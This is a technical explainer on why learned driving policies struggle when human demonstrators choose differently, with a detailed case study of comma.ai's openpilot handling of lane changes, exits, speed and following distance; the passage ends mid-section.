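# Learned driving policies and human intent when drivers choose differently

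## Why human driving does not say where the car should go

A driving policy is the function that turns what an automated car senses into a planned path or a control action, such as a steering angle. In a learned driving policy, that function is a neural network that engineers usually train on recordings of people driving. The approach goes back at least to 1988, when Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a neural network that steered a road vehicle. It is appealing because ordinary traffic supplies examples of manoeuvres such as merging or getting round a parked lorry, so nobody has to write rules for them.

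People in the same situation do not all do the same thing, though. A kilometre before a motorway exit, one driver moves over at once, another waits for a larger gap, and a third stays in lane because they are going to the next town. None of them is driving badly. The car can follow only one course, so a system trained on recordings of many drivers has to reduce their choices to one. A passenger or an engineer can make that choice, or a traffic rule can determine it. By default, the formula that measures training error determines it unintentionally.

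### Behaviour cloning

A demonstration is a recorded stretch of human driving that serves as a training example. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to use demonstrations, trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action or path from what the car sensed at that moment. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write this as a search for the network weights that give the lowest total imitation cost. With squared error as the cost, the search is

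$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \pi(o_i;\theta)-a_i\rVert^{2}$$

where $o_i$ is what the car sensed in example $i$, $a_i$ is what the driver did, $\pi$ is the policy and $\theta$ stands for its weights. Nothing in the sum refers to collisions, to the law or to arriving anywhere. A policy gets a low cost by predicting people well.

A policy can predict a driver's action without knowing the reason for it. Codevilla and colleagues describe an example they call the inertia problem. A car that is standing still at one instant is nearly always standing still at the next, so a cloned policy can learn to associate low speed with not accelerating. In their simulator, such policies stopped too much and had trouble setting off again. Cloned policies can also drift, as small errors carry the car into situations that no demonstrator recorded. One answer to drift is on-policy training,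 which uses situations that the policy's own actions have produced. Even if a network had neither fault, the drivers it learned from could still choose differently.

### The average of two reasonable actions

Suppose that a hundred drivers approach an exit and that the sensors record the same scene for all of them. Lanes are 3.5 m wide. Sixty drivers move one lane to the right and forty stay, so a few seconds later sixty cars are 3.5 m to the right of where they began and forty are at 0. The policy has to output one number, $a$, for the sideways movement. Its average squared error is

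$$L(a)=0.6\,(a-3.5)^2+0.4\,a^2$$

The derivative is $2a-4.2$, which is zero at $a=2.1$. The lane line is 1.75 m from the centre of the original lane, so the policy with the lowest error puts the middle of the car 35 cm past the line, with its body in both lanes. The error there is 2.94. Changing lane fully, as the majority did, gives an error of 4.9, and staying gives 7.35. Training therefore moves the policy away from both choices the drivers made.

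This is true of squared error for any spread of actions. The average squared error equals the variance of the actions plus $(a-\text{mean})^2$. The policy controls only the last term, which is zero when $a$ equals the mean. Recording a million drivers who split 60/40 would make the estimate more certain, but the action that minimizes the error would still be 2.1 m.

The choice of error measure also affects where the car goes. Codevilla and colleagues use absolute error, which they say tracks driving performance better. Absolute error is lowest at the median, which in this example is 3.5 m, a clean lane change. This amounts to following the majority of drivers, although nobody chose that rule. If 49 of the hundred drivers had moved instead of 60, the same formula would have kept every car in its lane.

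Averaging is less of a problem for following distance than for lane position. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who keeps a time headway of one second (the time needed to cover the gap at the current speed) is 30 m behind the car in front, and a driver who keeps two seconds is 60 m behind. The mean is 45 m. Nobody in the recordings chose that gap, but it is an ordinary one. Every distance between 30 and 60 m is drivable, whereas most positions between two lane centres are not. The averaged gap may still suit neither driver, but this affects only comfort and safety margin.

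Many differences between drivers who agree about where to go still make the average of their paths undrivable. Timing is one example. *A Comprehensive Examination of Naturalistic Lane-Changes* (Lee, Olsen and Wierwille, 2004) reports that single lane changes took 6.3 seconds on average in the recordings it analysed. If two drivers both want the exit and start such a lane change ten seconds apart, the first finishes nearly four seconds before the second begins. During that gap, the mean of their two paths runs exactly along the lane line.

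### Keeping the options apart

The standard repair is to let the network output several options instead of one. Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, give the risk of "intermediate regression results" as a reason for moving away from planners that predict a single path. One way to do it is a mixture loss. The network outputs a probability distribution with several humps:

$$p(a\mid o)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(o)\;\mathcal{N}\!\left(a;\,\mu_k(o),\,\sigma_k^2(o)\right)$$

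Each hump $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, a width $\sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to one. Training adjusts all of them to make the actions people took as probable as possible. Squared error is the special case with one hump of fixed width. In the exit example, the best fit with two humps puts one at 3.5 m with weight 0.6 and the other at 0 m with weight 0.4. If drivers scatter by about 30 cm around the lane centre, the straddling position of 2.1 m is more than four standard deviations from the nearer hump, so the policy gives it almost no probability. Emuna, Borowsky and Biess (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks*, built a policy from three such humps for a simulated road with obstacles, and say they chose three arbitrarily.

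Multi-hypothesis losses do something similar with whole paths. The network proposes a fixed number of candidate paths and scores each one. Training corrects only the candidate nearest to the path the driver took, and raises its score. Recordings of people who stayed in lane therefore never alter the path of the candidate that changes lane, so the two do not blend. The planner of Song and colleagues keeps eighteen candidates, six for each of three commands (left, right and straight). *MeanFuser* (2026) draws its candidates from a mixture of noise distributions. In one scene, it produces both a path that keeps the lane and a path that moves left. Shifting the centre of the noise also raises the planned speed in one scene from 3.45 to 9.11 m/s, which the paper describes as a move from conservative to aggressive driving.

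The network therefore keeps the options separate, but it has no basis for choosing one over another. The weight of 0.6 is the share of past drivers who took the exit, and it carries no information about where today's passenger is going. Always choosing the option with the largest weight sends every car down the exit. Choosing at random in proportion to the weights reproduces the overall traffic fairly well, but leaves each passenger's route to chance. Averaging the options gives 2.1 m again.

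The lottery has another defect if the policy repeats it at every step. With a 60/40 choice, the chance that five independent draws agree is $0.6^5+0.4^5$, or about 9%, so at ten decisions a second the car will nearly always have changed its plan within half a second. Always taking the highest-scoring candidate is steadier, but two close scores can still swap places from one camera frame to the next. Song and colleagues warn of "vehicle trembling" for this reason. Their method finds the candidate closest to the previous step's path and combines it with a memory of earlier candidates to regenerate the whole set before choosing by score. On 17 scenes of turning traffic from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, this reduced the mismatch between successive six-second plans by 0.97 m, or about a third, and the collision rate by 26%, compared with an earlier planner, SparseDrive. The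 problem remains, although *MomADv2* (2026), a successor to that system, reduces the mismatch by another 6.6%. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) reports that a more varied set of candidates can make the jumps between plans worse.

*Drive-JEPA* addresses this by rescoring each candidate, with seven eighths of the final score coming from the learned score and one eighth from closeness to the previous choice. If both scores run from 0 to 1, closeness can overturn a lead of at most one seventh in the learned score, so the car keeps its plan when the options are nearly level and changes it when another is clearly better. This seems a sensible way to stop the car switching back and forth between plans. But when two exits are equally good, the car will tend to continue smoothly towards whichever scored higher first, even though nobody chose that exit.

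### Five reasons for two conflicting demonstrations

When two drivers choose differently, a recording shows what each did but not why. The missing reasons matter because they don't all call for the same treatment.

The drivers may have chosen differently because they had different destinations. In principle, this is the easiest conflict to fix. The policy can be given a navigation command, an input that tells it the route or manoeuvre wanted. Codevilla and colleagues add one to every training example (take the next right, take the next left, stay in lane). Recordings that split 60/40 at a junction then separate into two sets, each of them consistent. On the open road, though, the command leaves many choices unspecified. Lee and colleagues classified 8,667 lane changes by apparent motive. Leaving the road or preparing to leave it accounted for 23%, and entering it for another 8%. The largest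 group, 37%, were drivers getting past a slower vehicle, and a driver with the same destination could have stayed behind it.

Drivers also differ in taste. Some people dislike sitting behind a lorry, and others dislike overtaking. Neither preference is wrong, so it makes sense to find out what the person in the car likes, or else settle on something most people find tolerable. One way to find out is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from someone's behaviour the trade-offs they appear to be making.

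The driver may also have perceived something that the sensors did not. For example, a driver may hear a horn and decide not to change lanes, but a car without microphones records only that the driver stayed in the lane. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built around this mismatch, which it calls the imitation gap. The paper begins with a maze in which the demonstrator always knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, while the learner sees only a small patch around itself. The learner should search first, but it never learns to, because no demonstration includes searching. Learners with the same view as their demonstrator quickly reached the best possible result, but the learner that saw less than its demonstrator did not. So the gap can make demonstrations conflict, and it can also leave the right action for the car out of the recordings altogether.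 The paper's driving example is fog, where a car that copies drivers from clear weather will go too fast, however consistent those drivers were.

For the driving experiments, Grislain and colleagues used Waymax, a simulator that replays recorded traffic from six American cities. They trained on 152,808 scenarios, narrowed or blurred the learner's view in five ways, and compared plain cloning with cloning plus a small penalty for hitting something or leaving the road. When the learner could see only 4 m around the car, the penalty cut the share of scenarios in which the car left the road from 7.2% to 4.3%, while the share with a collision stayed at about 24%. With the narrowest view, a cone, the policy trained with the penalty drove less like the human than the plain clone did, but spent less time off the road or overlapping another vehicle. This is what one would expect if the best way to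 drive with a restricted view is one that no driver with a full view uses.

It is hard to tell how much of this applies to real cars, because the experiment created the gap by restricting what the learner could see and did not measure what human drivers had noticed. The penalty also helped the learner with the full view, which collided in 21.2% of scenarios instead of 22.2%. The paper's explanation is that the recordings lack things like traffic sounds, but a penalty for crashing might help any clone, with or without a gap. The paper's firmer point is theoretical and comes from earlier work by Vuorio and others, which found that closing an imitation gap always requires prior information about the behaviour wanted, in addition to demonstrations.

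Some demonstrations are mistakes and should be thrown out, but somebody has to decide which ones. When Emuna and colleagues recruited four experienced drivers for their simulator, two had trouble keeping the car in its lane, and the researchers chose one steadier participant as the "expert" for the policy to imitate. That choice was easy with four people and a simple track, but it can be harder in real traffic. Lee and colleagues judged 70 of their 8,667 lane changes unintended, which is under 1%. In a closer look at 500 lane changes, mostly chosen for being urgent or risky, drivers signalled only 44% of the time, and individual drivers ranged from never to 92%. A missing signal could be a mistake, a habit, or what everyone does on that road.

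The last possibility is a local convention, a practice or rule that holds in one place but not in another. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, analyzed 321,945 trips by 2,468 drivers around Ann Arbor, Michigan. On local roads, traffic that was free to choose its speed kept very close to the posted limit. On highways it went well above the limit, and by the widest margin where the limit was lowest. Huang and colleagues call this a dilemma for robot drivers, since a car that keeps to the posted limit will be much slower than the traffic around it. A policy cloned from these drivers would fit in around Ann Arbor by speeding on the highway and obeying the limit in town, but it would follow the same conventions in a place with speed cameras and different habits.

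### How much drivers vary, and how much one driver does

Studies of ordinary driving suggest that recording only one person would remove some of the disagreement between recordings, because some of it comes from differences in taste.

Lee and colleagues followed sixteen commuters in Virginia over 23,949 miles. Each drove a saloon car for ten days and an SUV for ten days, with no experimenter on board. Taking both vehicles together, the driver who changed lanes least did so 0.16 times a mile and the driver who did so most about 0.50 times, a threefold difference. For any one driver, the rates in the two vehicles never differed by more than 0.11 a mile. That looks like a stable personal habit, but the commuters drove different roads and distances, so part of the difference probably belongs to the route. (The authors themselves describe the rates as quite consistent across drivers.)

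The samples for headway are larger. Huang and colleagues extracted 75,353 stretches of highway following, each longer than 50 seconds, from 98 cars with forward cameras, and calculated each driver's average headway. The mean of these averages was 1.42 seconds, and the middle half of drivers fell between 1.21 and 1.60 seconds. At 30 m/s that is a range of 36 to 48 m, much narrower than the 30 and 60 m in the example above. On local roads the mean was 2.07 seconds. Each driver's headway also varied from minute to minute. In the closest 2.5% of a driver's own highway following, the headway was about 0.44 seconds, or 13 m at 30 m/s.

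Brackstone, Waterson and McDonald (2009), in *Determinants of Following Headway in Congested Traffic*, compared only six main subjects, but on the same roads near Southampton. Their average headways ranged from 0.80 to 1.71 seconds on a motorway and from 1.06 to 2.54 seconds on a slower urban road. Speed alone explained 32% of the variation in headway, and speed and driver identity together explained 56%. Road type explained almost no further variation once speed, driver and the type of vehicle ahead were accounted for, so the longer gaps in town seem to come from lower speeds. Four of the six drivers followed trucks at least a quarter of a second more closely than cars. Differences between drivers were similarly important in a driving-simulator experiment, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026). Of the variation in average gap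 that the test conditions did not explain, 62% was between drivers and 38% was within them. The average gap also shrank by 0.13 seconds with each further drive.

Brackstone and colleagues also had five of their drivers drive the same urban road again some weeks later, at the same time of day. After the researchers allowed for speed and the vehicle ahead, four of the five kept a headway 0.18 to 0.27 seconds longer than before, which is 5 to 8 m at 30 m/s. The researchers doubt that the drivers were still getting used to the car, since each had driven it at least three times before and knew the road well, and they offer no other explanation. Recording only one person would therefore reduce the disagreement in the training data considerably, but a policy trained on both days would still be learning from two different headways by the same driver on the same road.

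## How openpilot handles lane changes, exits and following distance

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It runs on a device with cameras that owners mount on the windscreen and plug into a car they already have. According to TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* (2026), it works with more than 350 car models and has over 30,000 users. It can steer, accelerate and brake, but the person in the driving seat has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

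comma.ai wants the software to learn driving from recordings of its own users. Schäfer (2024), in *Autonomy*, writes as the company's head of autonomy that comma.ai never trained it to stay between lane lines or to follow any particular rules. The company makes a similar point about traffic lights and stop signs in *openpilot 0.9.0*, its notes on a 2022 release. Nobody told the network about either, and it learned to stop at them anyway.

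Although openpilot has few coded rules, several common driving choices depend on more than the recordings. The driver's indicator triggers a lane change, exits depended for a while on a picture of a map, and in the standard mode hand-written code still keeps the gap to the car in front.

### Why the likeliest human path drifts

comma.ai began with plain behaviour cloning. George Hotz, who founded the company and blogs as geohot, recalls in *Imitation Learning* that the first network predicted a steering angle from a camera image. It could not keep a car straight on a highway. It drove for perhaps ten seconds and then drifted to one side of the lane.

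The company's engineers explain the drift with a thought experiment. A driver exactly in the middle of the lane on a long straight road will most likely keep going straight. A driver 10 cm to the left of the middle will most likely do the same, since few people correct 10 cm at once. A network that predicts the most likely path will therefore plan to go straight from both positions. From the second position, nothing brings the car back to the middle, and the next small error adds to the 10 cm.

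A simplified version of Hotz's analysis shows how much this matters. Let $y_t$ be the car's sideways distance from the path a person would have taken, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error that the network adds at step $t$. Then

$$y_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,y_t+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance that the policy corrects at each step. For the network in the thought experiment, $\alpha$ is zero and the errors simply add up. Suppose it makes five predictions a second and is wrong by 1 cm each time. If the errors are always to the left, a car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane touches the line after 17 seconds. If they are random and independent, the typical distance after ten minutes is about 55 cm, and it goes on growing. With $\alpha=0.1$, the constant error levels off at 10 cm and the random one at about 2 cm. Hotz writes that the errors are in practice almost always correlated,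 which is the worse of the two cases.

Testing the network on recordings does not reveal the problem, because each image comes from where the human drove, regardless of what the network predicted. Hotz notes that such a network can reach a very low error on recordings it has never seen and still be unable to drive.

comma.ai's first remedy was a second network that estimated the positions of the two lane lines. The average of those positions shows how far the car is from the middle of the lane, and the software subtracted a multiple of it from the predicted steering angle. This worked well enough to ship. But it amounts to a rule that the car belongs in the middle of the lane, and people leave the middle for good reasons, such as giving a lorry more room. Hotz adds that lane lines have no clear definition to train on, and that the company came to call them its "original sin". Schäfer dates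 the first release that could steer well without them to March 2021, as an option, and makes July 2022 the date when it became the default.

### Training on the policy's own mistakes

On-policy training replaced the lane lines. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulators for this training, both built from recordings from comma.ai's users.

The older simulator estimates how far away everything in a recorded image is and uses these distances to redraw the image from a slightly different position. Engineers can then move the car off the driver's path and train the policy to return to it. The redrawn images are usable only within about 4 m of the recorded position. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements even if the car swerves towards them, and reflections and lighting at night come out wrong.

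The distortions also grow with the distance from the recorded path, so a network can learn to infer from them how far it has to steer back. A policy that relies on this shortcut does well in the simulator but fails on the road, where the images have no such distortions. To limit this reliance, comma.ai adds noise between the network that processes the images and the one that plans the driving, so that only about 700 bits of information per frame get through.

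The newer simulator is a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement. Goff and colleagues trained theirs on up to 400,000 one-minute recordings. In a method they call future anchoring, the network also receives images and positions from one second of the recorded future, and it generates video that leads to that future. The same network also predicts a path there from wherever the car is now, an output they call the plan model.

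A training run then goes as follows.

1. The simulator loads the first two seconds of a stretch of recording, plus a one-second piece from a few seconds later as the anchor.
2. The policy outputs an action, consisting of a curvature and an acceleration, from the images so far.
3. For the same moment, the plan model outputs a path to the anchor. A model of the car converts this path into the action that the policy should have chosen.
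4. The simulator carries out the policy's own action, with disturbances such as steering delay and wind, and the world model generates the next image from the new position.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the run reaches the anchor. Training then adjusts the policy to predict the plan model's actions from the history alone.

This supplies the missing correction for the car that is 10 cm off centre. The recorded driver was in the middle of the lane a few seconds later, so the plan model's path leads back there, and the policy learns to steer that way without anyone having to define a lane line. Goff and colleagues call information about the future essential, because without it the plan model does not steer back from a bad position either. The thought experiment would predict this, since the plan model also learns from people who carry straight on.

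The anchor makes the generated video less realistic. Because the video must reach the recorded frames, the surrounding traffic has to end up roughly where it was in the recording, regardless of how the policy drove. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic light turns green to match the recorded future. Goff and colleagues tested image quality and whether the generated movement matched the commanded movement. When they commanded a sideways shift of half a metre, the world model produced a somewhat smaller one. They did not test whether the other vehicles react to the car as real drivers would.

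### Why the targets still conflict

Anchoring gives the supervising network information that the policy never gets. In the example of the hundred drivers at the exit, the anchor is one lane to the right in sixty recordings and straight ahead in the other forty. The plan model therefore produces a path to the right in some training runs and a straight path in others, each correct for its own recording. The policy has only the camera images, which are the same in both cases, so its training targets conflict just as the original recordings did. On-policy training teaches the policy to recover from errors around a driver's choice, but gives it no way to tell which choice to make.

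On-policy training might worsen this conflict. If the policy stays in its lane while the anchor is in the next one, the plan model still has to reach that lane in the time left. Moving the same distance sideways in half the time takes about four times the acceleration, so the targets would become more abrupt as the anchor approaches. Goff and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

What the policy does with conflicting targets depends, again, on the error measure. Its planned path has five alternatives, trained with a multi-hypothesis loss. The other outputs, which seem to include the action itself, use a single Laplace distribution with centre $\mu$ and width $b$. For an observed action $a$, the loss is

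$$-\log p(a)=\frac{|a-\mu|}{b}+\log 2b$$

The best centre is the median, whatever the width, as with absolute error. If the steering action works this way, then without further information the policy follows the majority of drivers at each moment.

A policy that follows the majority of drivers from moment to moment would hardly ever start a lane change. At 30 m/s, even the most frequent lane changer in the study by Lee and colleagues would change lane only once every 107 seconds, for about six seconds at a time, so staying in lane is the usual action at almost any moment. Drivers who all intend to overtake the same lorry will also start at different moments, so there may be no moment at which most of them are moving over. The policy could then stay behind the lorry indefinitely, even though every recorded driver passed it.

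### What the 2025 tests found

Goff and colleagues compared one policy that learned off-policy, from recordings alone, with two that learned on-policy, one in each simulator. They tested all three in MetaDrive, a simulator made by other researchers. In 24 scenarios, the car started slightly out of position on a straight or a bend and had to settle where a human driver would. In another 20, it had to complete a lane change. They also measured how closely each policy predicted the human path in 1,500 recordings it had not trained on.

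| | Off-policy | On-policy, redrawn images | On-policy, world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed the lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average path error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy that predicted human drivers best was by far the worst at driving. The recordings only contain positions that human drivers got into, so a policy can score well on them without having to recover from its own errors. The other two policies may have predicted people less accurately partly because they had learned to correct their position. If a person 10 cm off centre keeps going straight, a policy that steers back to the middle makes a prediction error.

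The tests are small, and the difference between 20 and 19 lane changes is a single scenario, which could be chance. The gap between off-policy and on-policy training is much too large for that. MetaDrive is a fair choice because neither on-policy version trained in it, so neither could rely on the quirks of the simulator it trained in. The tests cover only steering. In the lane-change scenarios, the researchers told the policy when to change lanes, so the results show that it can carry out the manoeuvre but not whether it can judge when one is worthwhile.

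The field data come from 500 openpilot users over about two months. With the policy trained on redrawn images, they made 47,047 trips and had openpilot switched on for 27.6% of the time and 48.1% of the distance. With the world-model policy, they made 40,026 trips, and the shares were 29.9% and 52.5%. Given these shares, people must have driven about two and a half times as fast on average with openpilot on as with it off, so they were using it mostly on faster roads, where there are fewer turns.

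The higher use of the world-model policy is encouraging but weak evidence that it drives better. The paper does not describe assigning drivers or trips at random, and a few more long motorway journeys in the second group could produce a difference of this size. People may also leave the system on when it drives slightly differently than they would, if the difference isn't worth correcting.

### The indicator as a command

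openpilot deals with lane changes by taking the decision away from the policy. In training, comma.ai adds a short signal to the policy's input just before each recorded lane change. On the road, the software sends the same signal when the driver switches on the indicator. comma.ai calls this kind of input a "desire".

The signal separates the conflicting recordings much as the commands of Codevilla and colleagues do. The policy no longer has to infer whether a driver wants to overtake a lorry or leave at the next exit, because the signal is the same in both cases. The signal also solves the problem of timing, because the driver picks the moment and the policy only has to learn how people move across once they have decided to.

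Training first requires finding the lane changes in the recordings. If the labelling misses some, the policy trains on drivers who change lane without any signal, and it may learn to do so itself. Attaching signals to drivers who only drifted towards the line would teach it to respond weakly to the signal. According to an early set of openpilot release notes, republished on the site NewReleases, an entirely new labelling method made the model better at lane changes. The same notes describe training data from more than 3,000 users in over 40 countries, so the labels have to work for a wide range of roads and driving habits.

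Drivers seldom start a lane change when another car is alongside, so nearly every turn signal in the training data comes before a lane change that was possible. A policy could learn from this to move whenever the signal is on, without learning to check for a gap. In cars with factory blind-spot monitors, openpilot blocks the lane change if the monitor detects a car. In *A drive to Taco Bell* (2022), comma.ai's engineers write that they relied on those sensors to judge whether a lane change was safe, and planned to add a model trained on camera images. Drivers who signal for a lane change also have to check for themselves that the lane is clear.

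### Exits and the Taco Bell drive

An exit is harder for a majority rule than an ordinary lane change because the meaning of "staying in lane" can be unclear. Where a lane widens and then splits, the exit branch and the branch that continues along the motorway are both extensions of the car's lane. At the end of 2021, comma.ai announced a model that did not take exits, which it said users had requested. The official notes on NewReleases list improved behaviour around exits. Always staying on the motorway is a sensible default when the software has no information about the driver's destination, but it is wrong for drivers who want to leave.

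In February 2022 the company promised that by the end of the year openpilot would drive from the company's office to a Taco Bell without the driver taking over. The version current at the time needed nearly a dozen interventions and other inputs on that route, for things such as red lights, sharp turns, lane changes and exits. Later that year the engineers made the drive in a Kia EV6 and published a video of one successful drive, with its logs and code. They had chosen this single route and worked on it, so the demonstration gives little evidence of how often the same software would succeed elsewhere.

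The main addition was a picture of a map with the route drawn on it. A separate network compresses the picture into a set of numbers, which the policy receives along with its input from the cameras. For training, comma.ai works out afterwards which way the driver went in each recording, draws that route on the map, and gives the policy the map as an input. Since the map always shows where the driver is about to go, the best way to predict the driver is to follow the map. On the road, the map shows the route to the passenger's destination instead.

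This makes the map a limited version of the anchor. Both come from the driver's future, but the anchor contains everything about the next few seconds, including when the driver changed lanes and how close the car came to others. The map contains only the route, which a passenger can state in advance. Among the hundred drivers approaching the exit, the map distinguishes those who took the exit from those who did not, but it doesn't distinguish a driver who changed lanes a kilometre early from one who waited for a larger gap.

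For the Taco Bell drive, the engineers settled that remaining choice with two hand-written rules:

- After passing an on-ramp, the car changes lane once, in case the lane it is in is about to become an exit.
- When an exit is coming up, the car changes lane towards it until the cameras show no further lane on that side.

The engineers describe these rules as "undeniably not robust". The first makes the car change lane after every on-ramp, even when its lane continues for miles. The second takes it to the edge of the road whether traffic there is flowing or queueing. The engineers say they wrote the rules because the network lacked a long enough view of the route and the lanes. But even if the network had had a longer view, the recordings would still have included some people who move over early and others who move over late.

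The rules did not become part of the product. When comma.ai released the map input in 2023, in a mode for unfinished features, the car kept left or right at forks and exits, but the driver still had to start every lane change, according to the notes on NewReleases. A later version added written navigation instructions as a second input, according to *Releases*, a copy of comma.ai's release notes.

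The company then removed the whole feature, so drivers once again have to take exits themselves. Schäfer explains that it was slowing down work on speed control, which mattered more to the company, and that it will return once a lack of navigation causes most of the occasions on which users switch openpilot off. That condition is hard to meet because people use the software mainly on fast roads, where a journey may include only one or two exits. The feature does not appear to have returned by September 2026. The notes on the 2026 release *openpilot 0.11* mention a "real navigation stack", but this refers to how users move between menus on the device's screen. Notes from later in 2026 cover matters such as driver monitoring and overheating.

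### Driving style as an input

The Taco Bell version also included an experiment with driving style. comma.ai's engineers classified some of the drivers in their fleet by how strongly they accelerated, braked and cornered, then trained a policy with the driver's class as an additional input. During training, this input is the class of the driver who made the recording, but on the road anyone can set it to the style they want.

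In principle, this resolves disagreements between drivers that the map and the indicator can't. If brisk and gentle drivers take the same bend at different speeds, the extra input lets the policy learn a speed for each group instead of one for both. The drivers can also be classified without asking them anything, because every recording already contains the accelerations.

openpilot can steer and accelerate only within certain limits. The engineers chose the gentlest setting for the drive because its plans stayed within those limits more often, and the passenger's taste played no part in the choice.

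*A drive to Taco Bell* contains no measurement of whether the input worked. A useful test would check whether the car corners harder at the brisk setting on the same road, and whether its driving also changes in unintended ways. The labels give some reason to worry about unintended changes, because a person who lives among hills and roundabouts will show more sideways acceleration than an equally cautious person on straight roads, and a powerful car makes strong acceleration easier. A policy could then associate the "brisk" label with certain roads or cars. comma.ai had many drivers to choose from and may have allowed for this, but the write-up doesn't discuss it.

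The company later announced that a user setting for driving style would eventually become an input to the network. The notes on openpilot 0.10 and 0.11 don't mention such an input. In the meantime, users got a setting for the hand-written part of the software.

### Following distance

Averaging drivers' choices would cause fewer problems for following distance than it does for lane position, yet following distance is the choice comma.ai has been slowest to let the network make.

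In some cars openpilot only steers, and the manufacturer's cruise control keeps the distance. In the others, openpilot's standard mode, which comma.ai calls Chill mode, uses a conventional policy. It combines radar with the network's estimate of where the car in front is, slows down as the gap closes, and otherwise holds the speed the driver has set. For the 500 users in the study by Goff and colleagues, a conventional policy of this kind controlled speed and distance, and the learned policy only steered.

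The older simulator partly explains the delay, because it could redraw images only within about 4 m of the recorded position. At 30 m/s, a change of 4 m alters the headway by 0.13 seconds, while moving from a one-second gap to a two-second gap takes 30 m. The simulator therefore could not show the policy examples of following much too closely and then dropping back. The limit matters far less for steering, because 4 m is more than the width of a lane.

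In 2023 comma.ai let users choose from three driving "personalities". Standard kept the existing behaviour, relaxed left a larger gap behind the car ahead, and aggressive followed more closely and accelerated and braked more firmly. The company says the aggressive setting keeps the same safety buffer because the car makes up for the shorter gap by braking harder.

A car that brakes harder can follow more closely and still stop with the same space to spare if the car in front stops. At 30 m/s, a car needs 112.5 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², and 100 m at 4.5 m/s². The harder-braking car could therefore follow 12.5 m closer, which is about 0.4 seconds. (These numbers are for illustration and are not comma.ai's settings.) But passengers feel the harder braking, and the driver behind has 12.5 m less in which to stop.

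The personalities let drivers choose a headway to suit their taste, which fits the evidence that drivers differ from one another in a fairly stable way. The personalities are less suited to the variation within one driver that Huang and colleagues and Brackstone and colleagues both found, because a fixed setting applies the same rule every day. People may well want that from a machine they have to supervise, since a predictable gap makes it easier to notice when something is wrong.

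The more serious problem with the lead-car policy is that it may not detect the car in front at all. In the 2025 notes on *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai reported that it had been leaving out 78% of low-speed frames when training the network to detect the vehicle ahead. It changed the filter to leave out 52%, and says this significantly improved detection of stopped cars, especially when approaching them at low speed.

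In September 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into comma.ai's devices over five crashes that killed three people and injured eleven others (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). In some of the crashes, according to TechRadar, the car hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane. NHTSA has yet to verify what state the system was in during each crash, so nobody can yet say whether openpilot's own lead-car policy, a learned speed policy, the factory cruise control or the driver was responsible for braking.

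### Learned speed in openpilot 0.11

In Experimental mode, which comma.ai introduced with version 0.9.0 in November 2022, the car travels at the speed the network predicts a human would drive. It slows for bends and stops at red lights. The speed the driver sets is an upper limit, whereas in Chill mode it is the target. When Experimental mode launched, the lead-car policy still controlled the gap to the car in front, and comma.ai warned users to expect frequent mistakes.

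For some years, openpilot's Experimental mode used a network to predict where a human driver would be a moment later and a separate planner to work out how to get the car there. The engineers had to tune that planner to be, in their words, "just the right amount of aggressive". Version 0.10 removed the planner from Experimental mode and had the world model supervise the policy's acceleration directly. As a result, how firmly the car speeds up and brakes depends much more on what drivers did in the recordings and less on what feels right to an engineer.

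The learned speeds were still poor on open highways. The policy continued to train on redrawn images, which could not move the car far forwards or back, so its training included few examples of a car that was going too slowly and needed to speed up. According to NewReleases' *github commaai/openpilot v0.10.3*, an intermediate release changed the policy's design and the disturbances used in its training. Version 0.11, which kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot* dates to 17 March 2026, then moved all of the policy's on-policy training into the world model. By then the world model had two billion parameters, four times as many as the main model in the 2025 paper, and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of video.

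comma.ai tested the new policy by starting it on an empty simulated highway at various speeds, including from a standstill, and letting it settle. It reports that the policy is much more confident at reaching an appropriate speed than earlier versions were. With no traffic to respond to and no speed set by the driver, the result depends mainly on what people in the recordings did on similar roads. They did not all do the same. The anchor tells the plan model how far this particular driver got in the next few seconds, and therefore how fast they were going, but the policy has to settle on one speed for all of them.

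The policy's speed may not be legal. A policy that learned from people like the Ann Arbor drivers would speed on highways unless the driver set a lower maximum. Raising the maximum doesn't make the policy speed up, so a driver who wants to go faster has to press the accelerator or go back to Chill mode.

The available evidence on whether users accept Experimental mode is the share of recorded driving segments with it switched on, among cars that support it. comma.ai put the new model into its nightly test version on 19 January 2026, and reports that people on that version came to prefer Experimental mode to the conventional policy. Version 0.11 had the highest share so far. People who install nightly versions have volunteered to try unfinished software, so they are probably more tolerant of odd behaviour than most drivers and more eager to see the new mode work. comma.ai has been more cautious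 than these users. It plans to move learned speed control into Chill mode with version 1.0, and version 0.11 still uses the network's detection of the car in front as a fallback.

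## CausalDrive and the separation of destination from manner

openpilot's indicator signal and route map tell the policy what the driver wants, which the cameras cannot show. Years earlier, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, tested the same idea at junctions, in a simulator and on a model truck. Pomerleau had already noticed in ALVINN what happens without such a signal. At a fork, his network could favour two very different directions at once, and the steering often swung between them.

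Their remedy, a navigation command with every training example, adds one input, $c_i$, to the behaviour-cloning formula:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi(o_i,c_i;\theta),\,a_i\big)$$

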